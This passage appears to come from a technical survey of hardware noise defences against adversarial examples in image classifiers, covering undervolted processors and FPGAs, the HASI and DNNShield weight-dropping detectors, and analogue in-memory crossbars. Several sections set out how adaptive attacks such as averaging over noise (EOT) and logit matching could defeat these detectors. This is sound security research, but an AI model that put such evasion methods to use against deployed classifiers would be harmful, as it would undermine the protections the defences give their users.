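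These faults were also generated in software. The i7-5557U made one error in 100,000 multiplications when its voltage was 115 mV below normal. A rate of one in ten is 10,000 times higher, and whether a real processor can reach it without crashing is an open question, even with the dedicated core and voltage regulator that Islam and colleagues suggest for the detector.

The paper's best argument for undervolting is that it adds no time, while generating the noise in other ways slows the detector and uses more energy. Adding noise after every multiply-and-add step with the processor's true random number generator made the detector run about 62 times slower and use about 112 times as much energy. A software generator made it run about 4 times slower and use 5.7 times as much energy.

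The defence needs access to the processor's voltage control, which an attacker could also use. Murdock and colleagues used the same control, an undocumented register, to extract encryption keys from protected programs on Intel processors. Intel responded with an update that disables undervolting through that register, according to *PMFault* (2023). The claim that the defence needs no change to hardware or software therefore holds only for processors that still allow such undervolting.

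### An FPGA design that relies on repeating errors

In *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021) assume that undervolting errors occur in random places that differ between chips but stay the same on any one chip. This lets the defender train the network to tolerate the errors of the chip it runs on.

To set up a device, the manufacturer or the device itself first lowers the voltage step by step and records the error rate at each setting. The device then fine-tunes the network on less than 0.6% of the original training images. It makes each prediction at low voltage, with errors, but calculates the weight updates at normal voltage. The training targets are the original network's probabilities for all the classes rather than a single correct label, and they are softened to give the less likely classes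 more weight.

The device can then use the network for correction or detection. For correction, it runs the network once at low voltage and accepts the result. For detection, it runs the original network at normal voltage and the fine-tuned one at low voltage, and flags the image if the labels differ.

Majumdar and colleagues tested correction and detection on DenseNet with CIFAR-10 and VGG16 with ImageNet, using ten attacks or variants and 100 adversarial images for each. On average, correction restored the right label for 50% to 55% of adversarial images, and detection caught 77% on DenseNet and 90% on VGG16. Results varied widely between attacks. In one VGG16 setting that handled 90% of clean images properly, correction worked on about 65% of the L2 Carlini-Wagner images but only 10% of those from the fast gradient sign method.

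The experiments also used artificial errors instead of real voltage errors. The FPGA circuits on the board shared a power supply with an ordinary processor, and the program that ran the accelerator kept crashing once the voltage was low enough to cause errors. Majumdar and colleagues therefore flipped random bits in the accelerator's multipliers at a chosen rate, and did the fine-tuning and most of the tests in a software simulation. They did measure power at the low voltages. Correction used about 30% less energy than the unprotected network, while detection, which needs two runs, used about 70% more.

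At an error rate of 2%, the VGG16 network classified almost no clean images correctly without fine-tuning and 80% with it. Fine-tuning also more than tripled the correction rate on ImageNet, but it is unclear how much of this gain came from the errors. The attacker had prepared the images on the original network, and fine-tuning changes the weights, which can spoil an attack on its own. Testing a fine-tuned network at normal voltage would have shown how much the errors contribute, but all three designs in the comparison had errors.

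A simple software filter detected adversarial images about as well as undervolting did. At settings that passed about 93% of clean images, undervolting caught 85.2% of adversarial images on ImageNet and 81.3% on CIFAR-10. Smoothing the image with a small median filter and checking whether the prediction changed caught 79.4% on ImageNet and 85.4% on CIFAR-10. Combining the two methods caught around 90% on both datasets but also flagged slightly more clean images.

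### Attackers who knew about the FPGA defence

Majumdar and colleagues also built two attacks, both based on Carlini-Wagner, that took the defence into account. In the first, the attacker had no device and added random noise to the network while preparing the images. In the second, the attacker owned a device with the defence and prepared the images on it with its errors present. The researchers then ran the images on a different simulated device with its own pattern of errors.

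| Error rate | Detected, attacker used another device | Detected, attacker used random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 81% | 88% |
| 0.4% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.8% | 95% | 96% |
| 1% | 98% | 99% |
| 2% | 100% | 100% |

Owning another device helped the attacker a little at low error rates and not at all at the highest, where the defence also mishandles about a fifth of clean images. This is reasonable evidence that an attack fitted to one chip fails on another. It does not cover attackers who can measure the target chip itself, or those who average over many devices to attack a whole product line.

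### Do the errors change or repeat?

Majumdar and colleagues fine-tune a network to the error pattern of one chip, which works only if some of that pattern persists from run to run. If the errors changed completely, they could still train the network to tolerate errors in general. *SecureVolt* needs the errors to vary, because an undervolted processor that repeated them exactly would be just another fixed classifier.

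There is good evidence that low-voltage errors in FPGA memory recur in the same bits. *On the Resilience of Deep Learning for Reduced-voltage FPGAs* (2020) uses published maps of which bits flip on particular boards at each voltage. The map differs from board to board because manufacturing leaves some memory cells weaker than others.

The evidence is mixed on whether these errors are random in processors. Islam and colleagues found that the position of the faulty bits varied for the same operands, and a statistical test supported randomness. But when Murdock and colleagues ran a loop that multiplied the same two numbers until the product was wrong, the same single bit flipped every time in that configuration. Their attack on encryption relied on predictable errors.

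*Stochastic-HMDs* (2021) says that timing errors "should be systematic" for a given chip at a fixed voltage and temperature, but gives three reasons why they look random. Different operands use paths of different lengths through the circuit. A late signal causes an error only if the register's old value differs from the new one, which depends on what the circuit computed before. The temperature also varies across the chip and over time.

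Only the last of these is fresh noise. The dependence on operands gives the same image the same errors on every run, as in Defensive Approximation. The dependence on earlier values is also deterministic in principle, but other programs on the same processor would change those values in ways an attacker could hardly track. On a dedicated accelerator that always performs the same operations in the same order, the earlier values would be much the same for every run of the same image. This difference may be one reason the FPGA errors seem to repeat and the processor errors do not.

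An attacker who cannot predict each error may still learn which errors are likely. *GAVINA* (2025), a design for an undervolted accelerator, includes a model of these probabilities. In circuit simulations, the probability that a bit was wrong depended on the exact value being computed and on whether the neighbouring bits were wrong. The model stores these probabilities in tables and draws errors from them. It is meant to predict accuracy, but an attacker could use such a model to simulate errors for EOT.

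### Undervolting a graphics card during training

In *Faults That Fortify* (August 2026), Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues tested undervolting as a defence by running neural networks on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. They found that the errors were too small to protect a trained network. They repeated a multiplication a billion times at the normal voltage and at the lowest stable one, and compared the results bit by bit. Nearly all the errors were in the mantissa, mostly in its less significant digits, where they hardly change the number. A trained network's accuracy was almost the same at both voltages.

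They therefore moved the errors from inference to training. On an undervolted card, each of the many thousands of weight updates becomes

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (∇L(w_t) + δ_t),

where η is the step size and δ_t is the combined effect of the arithmetic errors. Omidi and colleagues suggest that this small noise steers training towards weights whose predictions are less sensitive to disturbance. Once training is finished, the network runs at normal voltage.

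The experiments used three networks, LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3, trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Each network went through ordinary and adversarial training, at normal and reduced voltage, with the same random seeds and starting weights. The reduced voltage was the lowest at which the card reliably finished training.

| Network | Normal voltage | Reduced voltage | Power saving |
|---|---|---|---|
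| LeNet | 1.031 V | 0.806 V | 38.8% |
| VGG-6 | 1.031 V | 0.837 V | 33.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 1.031 V | 0.806 V | 38.8% |

The clock speed stayed at 1,980 MHz. The savings are almost exactly the 38.9% and 34.1% that the square law predicts from the voltages. The saving for a whole graphics card would probably be smaller, because the law leaves out leakage and the card's separate memory chips.

Omidi and colleagues attacked all the networks with 100 steps of PGD, raising the budget until accuracy approached zero. The networks trained at reduced voltage were more accurate than their counterparts at every budget where either network still classified some images correctly. The same was true after adversarial training. The gap grew with the budget, but was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three. The paper plots the results as curves and doesn't tabulate the accuracies.

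Unlike the other undervolting designs, this defence produces a deterministic network, so ordinary PGD is a suitable test and noisy gradients cannot explain the result. It saves power only during training.

The voltage errors may not be what causes the differences in robustness. They are too small to change a prediction, and ordinary training adds much larger noise to the gradient by using a small random batch of images for each update. Even a tiny difference early in training can lead to different final weights, so two networks with the same seed can differ in robustness by chance. The consistent direction of the results makes chance a less likely explanation, but Omidi and colleagues, who call their findings preliminary, do not report how much robustness varies between repeated runs at the same voltage. Training several networks at each voltage, and a few more with software noise of the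 same size, would show whether the voltage errors are responsible.

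## Dropping weights at random to detect adversarial inputs

Voltage gives a designer only rough control over a chip's errors, since a few millivolts can change the error rate ten-thousandfold. Some of the researchers behind the undervolted FPGA also built a defence that sets the amount of noise separately for each image. *HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes an accelerator that runs a network normally, runs it again with some weights left out at random, and flags the image if the two outputs differ too much. Its successor, DNNShield, uses the same algorithm and has nearly identical detection rates, but the 2022 paper gives more detail and more tests.

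### Correction and detection

As with the undervolted FPGA, a defender can accept the label from a noisy run as a correction, or flag the image as possibly adversarial if a normal run gives a different label.

Weak noise can restore the right label of an adversarial image near a class boundary, but it doesn't change the label of one that is misclassified with high confidence. Noise strong enough to change that label may move the image into any of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Any such change is enough to detect the attack, but correction requires the new label to be the right one.

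Comparing labels misses many high-confidence adversarial examples, as the re-test of approximate multipliers and random precision showed. HASI and DNNShield therefore compare all the class probabilities, which can change substantially before the label does. They also add more noise when the network is more confident.

Similar detectors already existed in software. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, added noise to the image and checked whether the logits moved towards another class, on the theory that noise partly undoes an adversarial change. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018) describes a detector that alters the network at random and counts how often the label changes. The labels of adversarial images changed much more often than those of normal images.

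### The algorithm

HASI and DNNShield process each image as follows:

1. Run the complete network and record the class probabilities P.
2. Measure the confidence of this run by how far the largest logit stands above the average, as in the re-test. Higher confidence sets a higher maximum share of weights to drop.
3. For each filter, a small set of weights that responds to one pattern in the image, draw a random share between zero and the maximum. Drop that share of the filter's weights, smallest first.
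4. Run the thinned network and record its probabilities P′.
5. Compute the L1 distance between the two outputs, d = Σ|P′_i − P_i|.
6. Accept the image if d is below a low threshold, and flag it if d is above a high one.
7. Otherwise repeat steps 3 to 5 and average the distances from all the noisy runs. Compare the average with a second pair of thresholds, which lie closer together.
8. If the image is still undecided after a set number of runs, 4 or 8 in the experiments, accept it.

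The distance is 0 if the two outputs are identical and 2 if they have no overlap. Half the distance is the amount of probability that has moved between classes.

Suppose a network classifies images as cat, dog or fox. The thresholds are 0.2 and 1.5 for the first noisy run and 0.6 and 1.0 for each later run. An attacker has altered two of three cat photographs so that the network labels them "dog".

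| Image | Normal run (cat, dog, fox) | First noisy run | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Altered, A | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.75 | 1.74 |
| Altered, B | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.55, 0.15 | 0.70 |

The detector accepts the unaltered photograph and flags image A. Correction would have failed on A, because the noisy run labels it "fox". The result for image B is undecided. Comparing labels would have missed B, since "dog" is still the most likely class. If a second noisy run gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, its distance is 1.40, which brings the average to 1.05, just high enough to flag the image.

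Accepting undecided images reduces false alarms but helps the attacker, who only needs to keep the average distance at or below the upper threshold. In the tests, one noisy run was enough to decide more than 80% of clean images, and fewer than 10% needed more than two runs.

### Why the noise follows confidence

Samavatian and colleagues tested fixed noise levels by injecting errors into the internal values of VGG16. The detector caught very few attacks at error rates below 50%. At 100% it caught most of them but also flagged 80% of clean images. Varying the error rate with the model's confidence gave a high detection rate with few false alarms.

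They then ran 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial ImageNet images through the network eight times each at different noise levels. The outputs generally changed more for adversarial images. But weak noise hardly changed the outputs for adversarial images that the network classified confidently, while strong noise greatly changed the outputs for clean images it was unsure about, so no single noise level could separate the two groups. Strong noise had little effect on the outputs for confidently classified clean images, so the detector could use strong noise on all confidently classified images and weaker noise on the rest.

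Samavatian and colleagues support this rule with a formula from Cohen and colleagues for classifiers that take a majority vote over noisy copies of an image:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a noisy copy gets the most common label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The most common label cannot change if the attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of less than R. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, R is about 0.39σ. With p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.005, R is about 2.45σ.

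The formula supports the rule only by analogy. It concerns noise in the pixels and labels over many runs, whereas HASI drops weights and measures confidence in a single normal run. It also applies equally to clean and adversarial images, so it cannot explain why adversarial images are less stable at the same confidence. The evidence that they are less stable comes from the measurements, which cover only the attacks the researchers ran.

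### Choosing which weights to drop

Dropping weights entirely at random caused false alarms on more than 90% of clean images, because a run could drop some of the large weights that matter most. Dropping the smallest weights first gives finer control over the disturbance. Confidence still matters when choosing how many weights to drop. Dropping up to 20% for every image was too little to detect attacks, and a fixed rate of 80% caused many false alarms.

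The random draw therefore determines only how many weights each filter loses. An attacker who knew the share drawn for a filter would know exactly which weights were missing. Each run draws thousands of shares, since VGG16 has 4,224 filters in its convolutional layers, but an attacker can easily simulate these draws in software.

### How the accelerator saves work

Dropping weights saves multiplications only if the chip can skip them efficiently. Accelerators for sparse networks usually rely on a schedule prepared in advance, which is impossible here because the dropped weights change on every run.

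Before the network is used, DNNShield's software builds a table from the network's weights, with a threshold for each filter at each drop rate. If a filter has ten weights and the drop rate is 30%, the threshold is the value that three of them fall below. At run time, the software picks a random drop rate for each filter, looks up the threshold and marks the weights to keep.

The software then groups filters that have similar numbers of weights left. The chip processes several filters side by side, and each group takes as long as its slowest filter. Suppose four filters have 100, 90, 50 and 40 weights left, and the chip handles two filters at a time, processing one weight from each per step. Pairing 100 with 90 and 50 with 40 takes 150 steps, while pairing 100 with 40 and 90 with 50 takes 190.

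Small switches in front of the multipliers let each filter skip ahead to the input that its next remaining weight needs. In the paper's illustration, where four filters share a stream of inputs, this raises the average from 2 to 3.5 multiplications per clock cycle.

Samavatian and colleagues built the design on an FPGA by modifying CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from the chip maker Xilinx. The table gives running time as a multiple of the unprotected network's time on the same kind of hardware.

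| Hardware | HASI | DNNShield |
|---|---|---|
| Modified accelerator | 1.6 to 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Ordinary processor | 2.3 to 3.0 | 2.4 to 4.5 |
| Graphics card | 6 to 20 | 15 to 25 |

The comparison with the graphics card probably overstates the need for special hardware. Most of the card's delay came from a slow random number function that the program called for every filter, and better software might avoid much of it. On the accelerator, support for skipping weights reduced the overhead by only 15% to 30%. Most of the overhead comes from running the network more than once.

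The additions to the chip are small. No type of FPGA resource in the published breakdown grew by more than about 1%, and dynamic power rose by 4.5%. Energy per image rises much more because the chip also runs longer. Multiplying total power by running time gives about 1.6 times the original energy for ResNet50 and 2.1 times for VGG16.

### Detection rates by attack

The main tests used the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD in several forms, each aimed at a particular wrong label, either the next most likely class after the correct one or the least likely class. Samavatian and colleagues report average detection rates of 86% for VGG16 and 88% for ResNet50, with 6% false positives for both. The table shows the attacks aimed at the next most likely class, with feature squeezing for comparison. Where two values of κ appear, the lower is for VGG16.

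| Attack | κ | DNNShield, VGG16 | DNNShield, ResNet50 | Feature squeezing, VGG16 | Feature squeezing, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 5 | 67% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 5 | 83% | 89% | 91% | 96% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 10 / 30 | 91% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 70 / 140 | 84% | 89% | 6% | 48% |
| EAD, L1 form | 10 / 30 | 91% | 98% | 78% | 98% |
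| EAD, L1 form | 70 / 140 | 78% | 88% | 4% | 46% |
| EAD, elastic-net form | 10 / 30 | 80% | 94% | 63% | 89% |

DNNShield has a clear advantage on high-confidence examples, where feature squeezing nearly fails on VGG16. Feature squeezing does better against the L0 and L∞ attacks, which used a low κ.

Examples aimed at the least likely class were easier to catch. On VGG16, the detector flagged 93% to 100% of them, compared with an average of 82% for the attacks in the table. An attacker who wants any wrong label would choose a nearby class, so 82% is the more relevant figure for VGG16.

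A false positive rate of 6% also means that most flagged images are clean when attacks are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 images are adversarial, a detector with an 86% detection rate flags about 9 of them and about 600 clean images.

### An attack that knew about the defence

Both papers test an attacker who knows how the detector works and tries to make an adversarial image behave like a clean one. The attacker picks a random clean image x_t from the target class t and minimises

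c · f(x′, t) + β · ‖y(x′) − y(x_t)‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂².

The first and last terms come from the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. The middle term, weighted by β, pulls the output probabilities y(x′) towards those of the clean image.

| β | Fooled the network, VGG16 / ResNet50 | Average L2 change | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% / 100% | 3.9 / 2.7 | 99% / 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% / 100% | 2.5 / 1.4 | 99% / 100% |
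| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 10.1 / 8.5 | 95% / 84% |
| 0.1 | 58% / 31% | 41.6 / 47.0 | 81% / 39% |

At the strongest setting, the detector caught only 39% of the ResNet50 examples that had fooled the network, but the changes to the images were visible. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, they would shift every colour value by about 30 of the 255 brightness steps. *DNNShield* adds the attack's success rates, which *HASI* left out, and these show that the attack often failed to fool the network. Of all the images the attacker tried, about 11% on VGG16 and 19% on ResNet50 both fooled the network and escaped detection.

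On VGG16, an ordinary attack, not adapted to the defence, did better than the informed one. The detector caught 78% of the EAD examples with κ = 70, which changed the image by an L2 distance of only 9.9. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less, so the informed attack was evidently poor.

### What the loss function leaves out

The random draw r appears nowhere in the loss. The detector measures how far the output moves when weights are missing, but the attack only matches the output of the normal run. Samavatian and colleagues argue that an image that matches a clean one in this way will also behave like it under noise, but nothing in the loss enforces that. A more direct attack would replace the middle term with

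β · E_r[ ‖y(x′; r) − y(x′)‖₁ ],

which is the average of the distance that the detector measures. The attacker can estimate its gradient with EOT, because a network with some weights set to zero is still an ordinary network. The drop rate depends on confidence, but the attacker could recalculate it at every step and treat it as fixed while computing the gradient.

Using probabilities instead of logits is another weakness. The derivative of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. The middle term therefore contributes little gradient once the network is confident. Probabilities also hide differences that matter under noise. With two classes, logit gaps of 10 and 20 both give a probability above 0.9999, but reversing the larger gap takes a much larger disturbance.

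The choice of target image also weakened the attack. Samavatian and colleagues picked the target at random and reported the average distortion, though they noted that a few targets led to much smaller changes. A real attacker could try many targets and keep the best result.

### Attacks on similar detectors

Samavatian and colleagues adapted the logit-matching attack from Tramèr and colleagues, who used it on CIFAR-10 against the detector from *The Odds are Odd*. The detector's designers had claimed 71% detection at a budget of 8/255. Matching the logits of a clean image reduced detection to 17% without averaging, and to 0% when the loss was averaged over the noise. The designers had already tried averaging an ordinary attack loss, with little success, so the attacker needs both the averaging and a loss that reflects what the detector measures.

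Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found the same pattern. At one noise level and a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 99.9% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples and 48.8% of those made with averaging over noisy inputs. It caught only 2.2% of those made to imitate the average logits of clean images both with and without noise. A new detector trained on these imitations caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% after the attacker adapted to it.

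The closest precedent for HASI is a detector that drops parts of a network at random and measures how much the output varies over about 30 runs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), the first informed attack on this detector failed, with 60% of examples still detected. The attack's loss was hard to optimise because it combined logits with an uncertainty score based on probabilities. A second attack summed the logit loss over many copies of the network with parts dropped at random, and 98% of its examples succeeded.

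The randomness did make that attack harder. On CIFAR-10 the change to the image had to be about five times larger, though it was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called random dropping the most promising of the ten detection methods they studied. HASI may have a similar benefit, and its confidence-dependent noise could increase it. But the failure of one poorly chosen loss function is weak evidence of how large the benefit is.

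### DNNShield's averaging test

In the 2022 paper, Samavatian and colleagues also tried an EOT attack. They injected noise that varied with confidence at every step, and report that the attack could not converge on a successful adversarial example. It also failed with a fixed amount of noise. They do not report success rates for these attacks or the number of draws or steps.

The attack's failure to converge is weak evidence that the defence is robust. EOT had already broken stochastic activation pruning, a similar design, and better-tuned attacks were far more effective against other randomised defences. An attacker could also aim for moderate confidence so that the detector drops fewer weights, but the attack in the papers has no term for this in its objective.

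No independent group appears to have published an attack on HASI or DNNShield. Later work on hardware detection includes *AdvScan* (2026), which analyses a chip's power consumption instead of adding noise.

### A plausibility check

Even without a new attack, one can compare the claimed detection rates with what is known about robust classifiers. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector for changes up to ε can be turned into an equally robust classifier for changes up to ε/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to use.

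If the detector flags an altered image, the classifier searches for any image within ε/2 of it that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. At least one exists, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any other candidate is within ε of the original, where a robust detector never accepts a wrong label. Detection is therefore easier than correction, but only by a factor of two in the size of the change.

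Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, and stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against attacks that did not adapt to them.

The same calculation is possible for DNNShield on ResNet50. Against the high-confidence L2 attack in the detection table, it missed 11% of adversarial images and flagged 6% of clean ones, and the network mislabels roughly 25% of clean ImageNet photographs. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves 58%. The attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 9.2. If DNNShield did as well against every attack of that size, the result would imply a classifier with 58% robust accuracy at half that distance, 4.6. The adversarially trained network that Tramèr used for comparison had 54% robust accuracy at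 a distance of 0.5. The estimate is rough because 9.2 is an average, not a limit, but a ninefold gap is hard to explain unless stronger attacks would escape detection much more often.

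## Noise in analogue processors

DNNShield needs extra circuitry and extra runs to make a network's output vary. An analogue processor's answers already vary slightly from run to run, because it calculates with electric currents instead of digits. Chip designers normally try to suppress this variation. From 2020, several groups used simulations to study whether it protects against adversarial examples, and in 2024 Lammie and colleagues tested this on a physical IBM chip.

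### Multiplying with currents

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. A digital chip has to fetch the weights from memory first, which takes time and energy. Analogue in-memory computing avoids this by multiplying inside the memory.

The memory is a grid of wires called a crossbar. At each crossing sits a device whose electrical conductance, the ease with which current flows through it, stores a weight. The chip applies each input as a voltage to one row. By Ohm's law, the device at row i and column j passes a current equal to the row voltage V_i times its conductance G_ij. The column wire collects the currents from all its devices, so by Kirchhoff's current law it carries

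I_j = Σ_i V_i · G_ij,

which is one entry of the product.

If a column has two devices with conductances of 50 and 100 microsiemens (µS), and the row voltages are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, each device passes 10 microamps and the column carries 20. All columns work at once, so a crossbar of 256 by 256 devices does 65,536 multiplications in a single step. A conductance cannot be negative, so designers store positive and negative weights in separate devices and subtract one current from the other.

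IBM's chip uses phase-change memory, a material that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and badly when they are disordered. Other designs use memristors, components that change conductance in response to a voltage pulse.

### Where the errors come from

| Source | What happens | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | A device ends up slightly off its target conductance | Fixed until the next programming |
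| Reading | The conductance fluctuates from read to read | Fresh |
| Drift | The conductance changes over hours and days | Slowly changing |
| Output circuits | Amplifiers add noise to the column current | Fresh |
| Wires | Their resistance lowers the voltage that reaches distant devices | Deterministic |
| Converters | They round the values entering and leaving the crossbar | Deterministic |

Part of the read noise, called 1/f noise, is strongest at low frequencies, so its errors are similar in reads taken in quick succession. Averaging m such reads therefore reduces this noise by less than the factor of √m expected for independent errors. Over a short period, however, it is almost a fixed error, which an attacker can measure.

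To recover lost accuracy, designers use hardware-aware training, which adds simulated chip errors while the network learns. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, developed a version for many kinds of network. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared several ways of hardening networks and found noisy training the most effective, but only when the training noise resembled the noise in use.

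### Early crossbar simulations

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated three memristor crossbars whose output currents fell short of the ideal by 7%, 14% and 26% on average. Their simulator was a small neural network trained to predict the column currents from the voltages and conductances. The same image therefore produced the same errors every time, so the errors were deterministic rather than random noise.

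The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the crossbar with the largest errors, under 30 steps of PGD.

| Budget | Exact digital hardware | Crossbar, attacker assumes exact arithmetic | Crossbar, attacker has a matching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.4% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| 1/255 | 19.6% | 55.0% | 28.8% |
| 2/255 | 0.5% | 17.2% | 1.9% |

The crossbar seems to protect well against an attacker who ignores it. But rounding the pixels to 4 bits in software left 55.3% accuracy in the same test at 1/255, and an informed attacker can defeat such a simple defence. In the last column, the attacker used backward-pass approximation, running the forward pass on the simulated crossbar and computing derivatives as if the multiplications were exact. This removed most of the gain, even though the perturbations were only an eighth and a quarter of the common limit.

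An attacker with the wrong crossbar model sometimes did worse than one with no model. Images prepared on the 26% crossbar reduced accuracy on the 7% crossbar to 43.5%, whereas images prepared with exact arithmetic reduced it to 17.6%. On the 14% crossbar, the mismatched model helped, reducing accuracy to 31.8%, compared with 46.1% for exact arithmetic. A rough model is evidently useful if its errors are close enough to those of the target crossbar.

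The Square attack tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that raise the loss. It needs the network's outputs but no gradients. When the attacker queried a digital copy, accuracy on the resulting images was 9.3% on digital hardware and 73.8% on the 14% crossbar. When the attacker queried that crossbar directly, it had no advantage. Its accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 67.5% on digital hardware. The slow simulation limited this attack to 30 queries per image, so neither figure shows what an attacker could do with more queries.

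In *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) reported that a memristive crossbar protected networks even when the attacker used the crossbar's errors. They measured protection by the drop in accuracy between clean and attacked images. PGD with a budget of 32/255 lowered one network's accuracy by 86.9 percentage points in software and 71.1 points on a simulated crossbar.

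That measure makes any hardware that lowers clean accuracy look more robust. If an attack cuts one network's accuracy from 88% to 1% and another's from 72% to 1%, the second loses 16 points less but is no more accurate under attack. Bhattacharjee and Panda also included the crossbar errors in a fixed set of weights, so an attacker has no random draw to guess.

### Crossbars and adversarial training

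Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, examined whether crossbar errors add robustness to networks that have already been adversarially trained. These networks were more sensitive to the errors than ordinary ones, losing on average about twice as much clean accuracy.

The crossbar's errors improved accuracy only when the attack exceeded the budget used in training. Under PGD with a budget of 2/255, a small CIFAR-10 network trained at that budget had 69.4% accuracy on digital hardware and 66.3% on the 26% crossbar. When the attack budget was raised to 8/255, the network had 16.2% accuracy on digital hardware and 27.8% on the crossbar. The attacker in these tests did not know about the crossbar.

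A designer who expects attacks of 8/255 can do better by training the same network against 6/255 and running it on exact digital hardware. That network kept 37.7% accuracy at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was 75.2%, almost the same as the 76.0% of the more lightly trained network on the crossbar. The stronger adversarial training therefore gained more accuracy under attack than the crossbar did, for a similar loss of clean accuracy, and that accuracy was measured by attacking the hardware the network ran on.

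Tao and colleagues also replaced the crossbar with exact arithmetic plus Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the crossbar's errors in every layer. For the network trained against perturbations of 2/255, the noise added at most about 5 points of accuracy under attack, less than half the crossbar's gain. Random noise therefore protected less than deterministic errors of the same size, at least when the attacker didn't know about either.

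Other researchers have used the imperfections to strengthen attacks instead. Lammie and colleagues cite four papers that exploit the behaviour of resistive memory to generate adversarial examples.

### The IBM chip experiment

None of this work had tested a physical analogue chip under attack. Lammie and colleagues did so on IBM's HERMES chip, which has 64 phase-change crossbars of 256 by 256 cells and holds about 4.2 million weights. Each cell has four devices, two for the positive part of a weight and two for the negative part. The researchers compared the chip with four simulated or software platforms, all running a small residual network on CIFAR-10.

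| Platform | Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software, full precision | Ordinary | 88.42% |
| Software, full precision | Hardware-aware | 87.80% |
| Simulated digital chip, 4-bit weights | Hardware-aware | 86.56% |
| Software model of the analogue chip | Hardware-aware | 84.85% |
| IBM analogue chip | Hardware-aware | 84.31% |

The chip was 4.11 points less accurate than the original network. Hardware-aware training accounts for 0.62 points of the loss, and the analogue hardware for the other 3.49.

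The team used three attacks: PGD, Square and OnePixel. Square and OnePixel use no gradients, and OnePixel alters only a few pixels. Attacks on the physical chip are slow, so for the main chip result the attacker prepared the images on the chip's software model. On the four other platforms, the attacker prepared the images on the platform under test.

For each attack, the researchers increased the number of steps and the size of the change together, stopping before a person inspecting the images would have changed the label. They plotted the attack success rate among images that the platform had first classified correctly, averaging ten repeats on platforms with random noise, but did not provide a table of values. In all three attacks, the original network was the easiest to fool, followed by the retrained network, the simulated digital chip and the analogue chip. The chip's software model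 gave nearly the same curves as the chip itself.

### What training added and what the chip added

Hardware-aware training made the network harder to fool even without analogue hardware, so a designer can get this part of the protection on any chip. Lammie and colleagues trained the network with random errors of about 8% in the weights, then measured the gain in ordinary software, where no noise could disturb the attacker's gradients. In *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit from training with simulated stuck devices, even when the training faults only partly matched those in use.

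The gap between the curves for the retrained network and the chip is the effect of the hardware. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because the success rate excludes images that the chip misclassifies without an attack. Suppose noise turned 3.49% of all images from right to wrong, and these were the easiest to attack. Excluding them would lower the success rate by at most 3.49/84.31, or about 4 percentage points, so the scoring can't explain a larger gap on its own.

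A more serious limitation is that each curve follows a diagonal line, along which the size of the change and the number of attack steps increase together. Gao and colleagues had found that many small steps within a fixed budget can substitute for averaging. Such an attack would be the natural test of a noisy chip, but the curves do not compare the platforms under one. Lammie and colleagues also do not describe averaging gradients over several noise draws in their attack on the chip's model.

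### Which noise protects

Lammie and colleagues then used the chip's software model to test each kind of noise on its own. They put noise either in the weights or in the column outputs, and drew it either once or repeatedly during operation. To make the four cases comparable, they adjusted the strength of each until clean accuracy fell by the same amount. For a 5% drop, the standard deviations were:

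| Location | Fixed noise | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.123 | 0.125 |
| Column outputs | 0.389 | 0.410 |

On average, fixed and fresh noise lowered accuracy by the same amount at almost the same strength, although accuracy varied more between draws of fixed noise.

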